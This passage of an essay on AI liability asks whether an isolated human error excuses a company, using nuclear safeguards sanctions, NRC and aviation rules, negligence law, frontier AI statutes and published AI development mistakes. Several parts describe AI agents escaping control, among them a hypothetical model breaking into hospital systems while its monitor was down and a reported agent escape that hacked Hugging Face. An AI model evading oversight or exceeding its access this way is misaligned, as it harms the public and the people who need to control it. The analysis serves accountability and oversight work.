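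The good inventory result therefore helped show that the company was honest, but not that its system was sound. The Commission also used the argument from routine against the company. ANF Lingen shipped containers regularly and planned to continue, and in the Commission's view the mistakes arose because the work was routine. A company that does something 350 times without trouble has good reason to expect that its staff will stop looking closely.

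The Treaty allows four sanctions, in increasing order of severity: a warning, the withdrawal of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside administration, and the withdrawal of nuclear material. The Commission ruled out a warning as too mild and chose administration for the full four months. The administrators could see every document, enter every office and give instructions to any manager or employee, but only on matters connected with safeguards. They were to check the plant's internal rules, amend them if necessary and supervise how staff applied them.

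This was a severe response to a forgotten pallet, but it targeted the specific fault. The plant lacked a second check, and the administrators had the power to make sure it got one. A regulator could do the same at an AI company by taking control only of how the company reviews settings changes and tests its monitors, without controlling its research or products.

### The Court's order and judgment

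ANF Lingen appealed to the European Court of Justice in October 1990. Under the Treaty an appeal suspends the sanction, so the Commission asked the Court to order immediate enforcement. The Court agreed on 7 December, two weeks before the administration was due to end.

In its order, the European Court of Justice acknowledged the plant's record of over 350 consignments. But it observed that the company had not known any uranium was missing until it learned of the export from third parties, and it concluded that the plant had to strengthen its monitoring. The judges evidently gave more weight to the undetected loss of three boxes of enriched uranium than to the plant's clean shipments.

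The order is weaker authority than it looks, though, because the judges had little to decide. The company had already tightened its own procedures and did not oppose the rest of the four months.

The company did contest the sanction itself. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993), issued two years after the administrators had left, dealt separately with whether the Commission could punish an infringement that was already over and whether the sanction was proportionate. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 52* (1993) summarises the arguments.

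ANF Lingen argued that an unintentional export caused by a simple error could not be a serious violation. The Court replied that any failure to meet the obligations was a violation and could lead to a sanction. The company also pointed out that the export had ended by the time the Commission acted. The Court found nothing in the Treaty that limited sanctions to continuing infringements.

The company's best argument was about proportionality. The day after the discovery, it decided to change its procedures, and the changes were in operation by 1 August, the day of the Commission's decision. Staff now marked emptied boxes and measured radiation whenever they loaded empty containers, and such a measurement would have caught the original error. The company argued that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead of appointing administrators, who had only made some recommendations.

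The Court upheld the sanction. It reasoned that inspectors could check the accounts, but administrators could impose measures against the management's will. The company's cooperation did not help, because nobody had established that the Commission would have found the voluntary improvements fully satisfactory without the sanction. That is hard for a company to prove. But the Commission also could not know in August 1990 whether the new procedures would last, and the Court left that risk with the company that had lost the uranium.

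### An operator that found its own failures

The Commission has imposed sanctions in eight cases under these rules, according to an article in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). It placed one operator, ANF Lingen, under administration and issued warnings in the other seven cases. The second case is hard to reconcile with the idea that an isolated error should be treated more leniently than a systemic one.

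In 1991 the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority ran a plant at Dounreay, Scotland, that recovered uranium from scrap. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) lists failures there over several months. Staff moved uranium without recording the transfers, left material out of an inventory and did not measure the contents of some tanks. Euratom's inspectors pointed out unrecorded transfers after an inventory in March, but such transfers continued after the operator modified the plant in August. Another inventory in November showed an unacceptable gap between recorded and actual stock.

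This seemed worse than one forgotten pallet. But the operator had carried out the November inventory, told the inspectors on site about the gap, withdrawn the plant's authority to operate and set up an inquiry. Further investigation reduced the gap to a level that did not suggest diversion. The Commission issued only a warning, mainly because the failures could not recur while the plant stayed shut. It also made allowance for the difficult chemistry of scrap, and no uranium had left the country.

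These differences make a strict comparison impossible. Still, the operator with one bad week received a heavier sanction than the operator with months of bad records, the opposite of what the isolated-mistake argument would predict. Stopping the run and telling the regulator would probably help an AI developer more than any evidence that the error was isolated. The company in the hospital scenario could do neither in time because it did not know that its monitor had stopped working.

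### Isolated acts under American nuclear rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and nuclear materials, publishes a policy on how it responds to violations. Under the version in NRC (2020), the agency holds licensees responsible for the acts of their employees, contractors and vendors, and may cite the licensee for violations those people commit. Versions from the 1990s allowed leniency for equipment failures that good management could not have avoided, but included the statement that the policy "should not be construed to excuse personnel errors".

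The current version took effect on 27 February 2026. The summary of changes in NRC (2026) does not mention the rule on responsibility for employees, and the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026), from July, still treats the February revision as the latest. So one employee's isolated error is a violation by the company, but the company can argue about how severe the violation was and how the NRC should respond.

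Severity runs from level IV, for less serious violations, up to level I. The NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions*, the staff document behind the 2026 version, explains how the agency judges a violation that did no actual harm. The potential consequences are low if at least one barrier remained that was unlikely to fail. They are substantial if only luck kept the company from exceeding a safety limit. According to the staff, what matters is whether the company kept adequate control of the situation. A violation that did no harm can still reach level I if an accident began or very nearly began, no barrier remained, and only luck prevented harm.

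Under this approach, the same slip can be trivial or very serious, depending on what other safeguards were in place. Suppose two AI companies each lose their monitor for nine days because an engineer mistypes a setting, and neither model does anything wrong. The first company ran its model on machines with no internet connection, so it still had a strong barrier. The second had given its model internet access and relied on the monitor alone, so it avoided harm only by luck.

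One commenter on the proposal objected that phrases such as "realistic likelihood" and "credible scenarios" were subjective, and that the NRC's regional offices would apply them differently. The staff answered that the detailed examples elsewhere in the policy would guide decisions, and kept the wording. The objection has some force, because nuclear engineers still disagree about what is credible despite decades of data on how often valves and pumps fail, and AI developers have far less data. The staff also proposed to clarify what "isolated" means in the policy's examples of violations. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the Commission approved the package with edits in November 2025.

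An isolated error can lead to a milder response for the company. The NRC does not normally issue a formal notice for a level IV violation if the company operating the reactor records the problem in its corrective action programme, restores compliance within a reasonable time and is not repeating an earlier failure. The NRC still treats the failure as a violation, but a "noncited" one.

In the 2020 version, even a deliberate low-severity violation could qualify if it was the isolated action of an employee without management involvement. The company also had to find the violation itself and tell the NRC promptly, and the employee could not be a senior official. The violation could not be the result of weak audits or supervision, and the company's remedial action had to be strong enough to deter other staff. These conditions resemble the misconduct defence in American workplace safety law, but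 a company that meets them all avoids only the formal notice.

For a more serious violation, the NRC decides whether to impose a fine partly by considering whether the company found the problem itself, how promptly and thoroughly it corrected the problem, and whether it had other serious violations in the previous two years. A clean record can therefore affect the fine, but it doesn't change the finding that the company committed a violation.

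### Just culture in aviation

Aviation is often cited as an industry that forgives honest mistakes, but this leniency covers the people who make them, not the companies that employ them. Regulation (EU) 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others to report incidents that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, normally within 72 hours. To encourage reporting, it adopts "just culture", under which front-line staff should not be punished for acts or decisions that fit their experience and training, while gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable.

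An employer may not penalise staff based on what they report, or what a colleague reports about them, except for wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. If a mechanic reports that she fitted the wrong bolt, the airline cannot dismiss her based on that report.

The airline must pass the report to the authorities, analyse the incident, take any corrective action that safety requires and monitor whether that action works. If another mechanic fits the same wrong bolt six months later, the first report shows that the airline knew about the problem. An airline that sent the first mechanic on a course but left two nearly identical bolts in the same tray would find its response hard to defend.

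The regulation does give the company some protection. Authorities generally may not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach they learned of only through a report, and nobody may use the reports to attribute blame or liability. These rules encourage reporting, but a claimant can still prove the case with other evidence.

Compensation shows the split most clearly. Under the Montreal Convention, which governs most international flights, an airline cannot contest liability for a passenger's death or injury in an accident up to 151,880 special drawing rights (an international unit of account), about $200,000. Above that amount, it can avoid liability by proving that negligence by the airline or its "servants or agents" did not cause the damage. If the mechanic's honest error was negligent, this defence would fail, and the airline would have to pay even though she keeps her job.

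An AI developer could sensibly adopt the same split. It could promise not to penalize engineers for reporting their own mistakes, while accepting that the promise does not reduce the company's liability. If the company then blamed an engineer in court, other engineers would hesitate to report anything.

### How the size of the loss changes due care

These regimes differ in detail, but ordinary negligence law helps explain why dangerous work narrows the excuse of isolated human error. Learned Hand's formula compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents, so a graver danger justifies more precautions.

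Hand stated the formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours without a good excuse. Hand thought it was fair to require an attendant on board during the working day in a crowded wartime harbour, and the attendant's absence reduced the amount that his employer, the barge's owner, recovered.

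The formula can show how much the severity of an accident matters. Suppose an independent cross-check costs an AI developer $200,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 10,000. If the accident would cost $1 million, the check saves an expected $100 a year, and due care does not require it. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the check saves an expected $1 million a year, and the developer is negligent without it. The break-even point is a loss of $2 billion. The engineers and the rest of the system are equally reliable in both cases, so the developer's duty changes only because the loss would be larger.

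The British test of gross disproportion would require the check at a smaller potential loss. If a court took it to mean a cost-to-benefit ratio of ten to one, the break-even loss would fall to $200 million.

Courts took the gravity of harm into account long before AI. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker who could see with only one eye was hammering at a rusty bolt when a chip of metal flew into his good eye and blinded him. Employers did not normally provide goggles for that work. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that although every worker in the garage had the same chance of an accident, the council should have considered how much worse an eye injury would be for him than for his colleagues.

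The severity of the possible harm matters most when a check is expensive. Even a modest possible loss would justify an automatic alert for when a monitor stops reporting. But a second team that repeats every dangerous-capability evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year, so whether due care requires one depends almost entirely on how much harm the model could do.

American courts hold anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, strictly liable for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Courts have not settled whether training a powerful AI model is such an activity. If it is, proving that the harm came from an isolated mistake in an excellent system will be no defence to a claim for damages.

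### Losses larger than the company

A court can use the formula to decide what due care requires, but the formula works as an incentive only if the company expects to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the developer in the example has assets of $500 million. If the $10 billion accident happens, it will pay at most $500 million and go bankrupt. The cross-check therefore saves the developer an expected $50,000 a year, a quarter of what the check costs. A developer that cares only about money will leave it out, although the formula requires it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell.

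Compulsory insurance can help, because insurers have their own reasons to insist on cross-checks, but they limit how much they will cover. To cover larger losses, American nuclear law requires reactor operators to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, on top of their own insurance. AI developers have no comparable fund.

Regulators can also act before anybody is hurt, as the Commission did at Lingen, where there was no injury to compensate. The threat of administration worries a poor company as much as a rich one, so regulators in dangerous industries have good reason to punish a missing check without waiting for the harm it might have prevented.

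The probability is another weak point. The example assumed a reduction of 1 in 10,000, but nobody has counted enough AI accidents to know the real figure. If the true reduction were 1 in a million, the same check would reduce the expected loss from a $10 billion accident by only $10,000 a year, and the formula would not require it. A developer can nearly always find a probability small enough to justify omitting a precaution. Courts should therefore be suspicious of a low estimate that the developer produced only after the accident.

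The formula also treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million, though most people would not. Money can replace a patent application's commercial value fairly well, but the board in the Murata case still demanded extra care because the loss was irreversible. Damages cannot restore the life of a patient who died when the hospital's equipment failed, and after a large enough disaster few people might be left to claim them. For such losses the formula sets only a minimum, and a developer that meets it may not have done enough.

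## What AI laws say about care and individual error

Most of the rules described so far concern patents, trenches and uranium. Legislators have since passed laws for developers of powerful AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the European Union has its AI Act.

The state laws rely heavily on a safety plan that each developer writes for itself, and they make it unlawful to depart from that plan. If an engineer misses one step in the plan, the company may therefore be in breach, even if the rest of its system was sound.

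### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on "large" ones with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that one incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight, so the company in the hospital scenario would probably have described its monitor in its framework.

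If a large developer fails to comply with its framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause does not mention intent, negligence or harm, and does not require the failure to be material.

SB 53 prohibits only "materially" false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It has no similar exception for a developer that breaks its own framework in good faith. Courts often infer from a contrast like this that the legislature omitted the limit on purpose. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists late amendments that softened the bill by adding the good-faith exception for statements and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but legislators still did not extend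 the exception to framework violations.

On the most natural reading, a single missed step is a violation, and a sound safety system can only reduce the penalty. A developer could argue that "comply" means following a plan in substance, so one lapse in 20,000 settings changes is still compliance. That argument is reasonable but probably weaker, because the legislature told courts to deal with minor violations through the size of the penalty, which has no minimum.

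Much will depend on how the company worded its framework. A nine-day gap would break a commitment to "monitor every training run above our hacking threshold", but it might not break a commitment to "maintain a monitoring programme designed to detect dangerous behaviour", because the company still had a programme. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, because an engineer's slip exposes a company with an ambitious framework more than one with a vague framework.

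California's SB 53 mentions "due care" only in the legislature's findings, as something on which collective safety will partly depend. No operative section requires it, and a developer that follows a weak framework to the letter has complied with the Act. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* argues that the Act's catastrophic-risk standard creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate, but the text gives this little support. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is closer to the text in treating SB 53 as a law about disclosing intentions. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

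A sound system does matter for the company's public statements. Suppose the company announced, on the fifth day of the silence, that it monitored all its models continuously. The statement was false, but the spokesperson believed it. To use the exception, the company would also have to show that the belief was reasonable, which is hard if nobody could tell whether the monitor worked.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, but SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so the injured patients might still be able to rely on it in their own lawsuits. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a statute and thereby caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would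 have done. This rebuttal is very close to a due-care defence, with the burden of proof on the company. It is unclear whether a court would apply the presumption to a company's breach of its own framework, given that the legislature chose public enforcement and a modest penalty.

### What SB 53 requires after a failure

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so the company in the hospital scenario would have to report.

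If the model had done nothing during the nine days, the company would probably have nothing to report, because a monitor failure is not in itself an incident. Even a break-in at another company might not count if nobody was hurt. Deception by the model would count if it was meant to subvert the developer's controls, happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. This makes safety systems harder to judge, because near misses show whether later checks catch what earlier ones let through.

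Regulators may also never hear of a lapse that harms nobody. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who report violations. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

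### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended text in March 2026. The version the legislature first passed would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard much like negligence. The amendment replaced that standard with rules modelled on California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

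The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, again makes a large developer liable to a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The clause requires no particular state of mind and sets no threshold of materiality or harm. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" them. A developer in New York will probably have to make more specific promises, so its staff will have more ways to break one by accident.

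Neither state defines what counts as a single violation. If a court treated the nine-day gap as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million in either state. If it counted each day as a separate violation, the maximum would be $9 million in California and $25 million in New York.

New York's Act does not prevent a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. This clause only preserves arguments that the developer already has. The Act defines "person" to include an individual, so the developer could try to name a careless engineer, but blaming an employee is no defence under vicarious liability. The clause also concerns only responsibility for harm, and a developer can break its framework without causing any.

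New York requires a company to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery. If a night-shift analyst saw the model connecting to the hospital but did not suspect an incident, New York could argue that the 72 hours had begun.

Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes penalties like New York's, a good-faith exception for false statements and no private right to sue. Most of the main duties start in 2028. Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), auditors must evaluate "substantial compliance" and the company's internal controls. This standard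 is much closer to a test of whether a system is normally satisfactory. A developer with one lapse could receive a good audit and still owe a penalty, though the audit would be strong evidence that the violation was not severe.

Congress could still override all three laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order by President Trump aimed at limiting state AI regulation, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes pre-emption as a stated federal goal. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 California was still proposing new safety legislation to fill a federal "gap".

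### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets separate fines for AI systems, such as recruitment tools, and for the general-purpose models that frontier developers make. Under Article 101, which covers the models, the European Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider "intentionally or negligently" infringed the Act. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

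An engineer's carelessness would probably count as the company's. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, a data protection case, the EU Court of Justice held that a company is liable for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf. EU competition law also uses the words "intentionally or negligently", and under it the Commission does not have to show that senior managers knew of the infringement.

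A developer has a better argument that one slip does not infringe the EU AI Act at all. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These are duties to run a good programme, so one mistyped setting is not obviously a failure to mitigate systemic risk, though failing to notice it for nine days might be.

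The developer could also argue that no duty applied yet, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines weaken that argument by treating a model's life cycle as beginning with its large pre-training run. The argument is stronger for a model that the company never sells.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta declined. Under the safety chapter, signatories write a framework and assess at least once a year whether they have kept to it. They must record any departures, the reasons for them and any corrective measures, so the drafters evidently expected some departures. A company that recorded its engineer's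 mistake and fixed the cause would be doing roughly what it had promised under the Code, but in California it would be documenting a violation.

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious injury. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The hospital break-in would require a report within five days, or two if the equipment failure was serious enough.

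Under Article 99, national authorities impose fines for most other infringements of the Act. In deciding whether and how much to fine a company, they consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, what technical and organisational measures the company had taken, whether it reported the infringement itself and what it did to reduce the harm. These factors closely follow those in the GDPR. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court read the GDPR as allowing fines only for intentional or negligent infringements, and it would probably read Article 99 the same way. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but it did not propose delaying the start of its own power to fine model providers.

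### State laws that reward a risk programme

Colorado's and Texas's laws come closer to a due-care defence. They concern discrimination and other harmful uses of AI, so neither would help the company in the hospital scenario.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. A court would presume reasonable care if the developer had met the Act's documentation and disclosure requirements. A developer also had an affirmative defence if it found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise complied with a recognised risk framework, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had to report any discrimination it discovered to the Attorney General within 90 days. The legislature postponed the Act from February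 to June 2026 and then took up a rewrite, so the defence is more useful as a drafting model than as protection for developers.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, including unlawful discrimination. An engineer's accidental error lacks that intent, so the company needs no defense for it. The Act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, and it protects defendants that discover their own violations through testing or substantially comply with NIST's framework for generative AI. The Attorney General must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing.

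An older Ohio law does apply to claims for damages. Since 2018, it has given a company sued over a data breach an affirmative defence if the company created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The defence covers claims that the company failed to implement reasonable security controls, but it is less clear whether it covers claims that the employer is vicariously liable for one employee's carelessness. Because the company must have complied with its programme, a single missed step could also lose it the defence.

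| Law | Required conduct | What triggers a penalty | Effect of a sound system | Report after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Follow one's own published framework | Any failure to comply; no mental state or materiality stated | Mitigation, through severity | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same | Mitigation, through severity | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
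| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | Intentional or negligent infringement | May show there was no infringement; otherwise mitigation | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Duties for AI systems | Probably intentional or negligent infringement | The same | Varies with the system and the harm |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Reasonable care against discrimination | Lack of reasonable care or breach of specific duties | Presumption of care; defence if the developer cures the violation | 90 days |
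| Texas, 2025 Act | No AI intended for listed harms | Intent | Defence | No general duty |

### Enforcement so far

The most important case so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July escape, in which the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state alleges a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is seeking injunctions, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the surrender of profits. No court has ruled on the allegations.

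The isolated-mistake argument is weak against liability under the Unfair Competition Law. In *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that fairness to the defendant can affect the remedy but is not a defence to liability. Courts consider willfulness when setting the penalty, along with the seriousness, number and persistence of the violations. OpenAI has more room to argue about care against a nuisance claim, because the state must generally show an unreasonable interference with the public.

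In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office denies that the attack was an isolated incident. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, and broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

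The more damaging allegation is that OpenAI missed warning signs. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, and International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. But if the company did receive warnings for weeks, its position resembles that of British Nuclear Fuels, whose representative knew something had gone wrong and accepted an assistant's word that all was well.

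OpenAI has publicly responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That response makes OpenAI look less unusual but does not help it show due care, because a problem the whole industry knows about is foreseeable.

Four nonprofit groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies four days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction, so the court would not have to set a penalty. Private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property through the unfair practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens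 its mission, but the defendants will presumably dispute that these groups meet it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that covers their safety incidents. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. By making these demands, the FTC is seeking information, not accusing the companies of a violation.

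If the FTC does bring a case, its data security work suggests how it would treat an individual's error. In a 2014 statement marking its fiftieth data security settlement, it said that it looks at whether a company's security is reasonable, and that a breach alone does not prove a violation. Repeated failures make it harder for a company to argue that its security was reasonable. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) the Third Circuit thought that after the second attack, at least, the company should have realised that a court could find its security inadequate. The FTC can also act against a company for deceiving consumers about its safeguards, without proving that it meant to.

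### Negligence or strict liability for frontier developers

None of these laws settles who should pay when a model injures somebody. Like Ramakrishnan, the law professor Bryan Choi defends negligence liability. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he argued that the law should examine the conduct of the people who build and manage AI systems, and that strict liability shifts attention from them to the technology. A negligence trial over the silent monitor would examine staffing, reviews and tests, and other developers could learn from the findings.

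The economist Steven Shavell gave the classic argument for strict liability in 1980. A negligence rule makes a company take reasonable precautions but gives it no reason to do less of a dangerous activity. Suppose a training run is worth $2 million to a developer and, even with every reasonable precaution, leaves other people with an expected loss of $3 million. A careful developer pays nothing under negligence and goes ahead, but under strict liability it expects to pay $3 million, so it cancels the run.

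In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced models as abnormally dangerous. Under the American Law Institute's standard summary of tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks negligence law is inadequate here because a claimant has to identify a specific precaution the developer should have taken, and nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe.

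Weil also addresses losses too large for any company to pay. He proposes that when a model causes harm small enough to compensate, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. If an accident cost $10 million but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing $1 trillion, the developer would owe about another $1 billion. This would change the law considerably, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The amount would also depend on a probability that no court could estimate well.

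Cristian Trout (2024) prefers the nuclear power model, in which the operator is strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance. This makes victims more certain to be paid, though insurers have few AI accidents to use in pricing the risk.

This disagreement matters less than it seems for an individual's slip. If Grady is right about compliance errors, courts already treat a mistyped setting as negligence and hold the employer vicariously liable. Strict liability would change the outcome mainly where no employee was careless, such as an escape by a method nobody had foreseen.

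Strict liability would also change how developers treat their own records. In a negligence case, a log of earlier lapses can help a claimant prove that the company knew its checks were weak, so the company's lawyers may prefer that engineers write less down. Under strict liability, the company owes compensation whatever the log contains. Engineers would therefore have one less reason to keep quiet about a failed monitor, although the log could still affect punitive damages.

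## Documented mistakes in AI development

AI developers have already made mistakes like the one in the hospital scenario, and several have published accounts of them. Some attribute the mistakes to "human error", which may well be right but does not explain why nothing else caught them.

The seven cases below include slips by one person, deliberate changes by insiders and organisational failures, and some fit more than one description. As in the patent and workplace cases, it helps to know whether an independent check existed and whether anyone had already seen a warning. No court is known to have ruled on any of them, and most of the evidence comes from the company that made the mistake.

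### Slips that one person could have made

In 2019 a team at OpenAI was training a small language model to write text that human raters liked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al.) reports that a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever the raters disliked most. Reversing the reward normally produces gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a term that penalises unnatural text, so the model stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only when the run had finished.

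The bug was accidental and did no harm outside the lab, but leaving the run unattended overnight was a decision about how to organise the work. The researchers suggested a safeguard like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line halt production. Leaving the run unattended was reasonable for a small model in 2019, because the worst that could happen was probably a wasted night, but it would not be reasonable for a model that can break into hospital computer systems.

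In 2025 Anthropic left a safety dataset out of the training of Claude Opus 4. Its testers found that early versions would follow almost any harmful instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before users talk to it. One version, told that it was a shopping assistant for the dark web, tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, staff discovered that they had "mistakenly omitted" the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts, according to the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks.

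The error did no known harm, because the testers caught its effects before release. Anthropic did not think the omission was the sole cause, and it had to change its training methods in several ways to fix the behaviour. The final model very rarely follows such instructions. A program that compared the planned datasets with the loaded ones would have caught the omission at once. The patent board in the Philips case wanted a similar check, with somebody comparing the diary with the appeals actually filed.

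Of the seven cases, this is the closest to an isolated mistake in a normally satisfactory system. Someone forgot one dataset, and people doing a different job noticed the result. But Anthropic did not explain how the dataset was dropped or how long it was missing, so even this classification is only probable. Anthropic also did not need an excuse, because a developer has to argue that its system was satisfactory only when the later checks have failed too.

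Anthropic made another error that looked just as simple in March 2026, when it included a source map in version 2.1.88 of its coding assistant, Claude Code, on the public software registry npm. A source map is a debugging file from which anyone can reconstruct the original code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March and that copies reached several GitHub repositories within hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the file exposed more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic blamed "human error" in packaging the release, said that no sensitive customer data or credentials had been exposed, and promised measures to prevent a repeat.

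A file similar to the one behind Anthropic's March leak had already exposed the code of an earlier version in February 2025, according to BeyondMachines. Five days before the March leak, a configuration error in Anthropic's content management system also exposed about 3,000 unpublished files, and the company blamed human error for that too. Searching every package for source maps before release would have taken almost no effort, and the company had a reason to do it after February 2025. If it had no such check, the March leak was an organisational failure. If it had one and somebody bypassed it, the company has a better defence, but its public statement does not make clear which happened.

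The leak exposed a product's code but did not make any model more dangerous. Leaking a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) through the same kind of error would be far worse, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok

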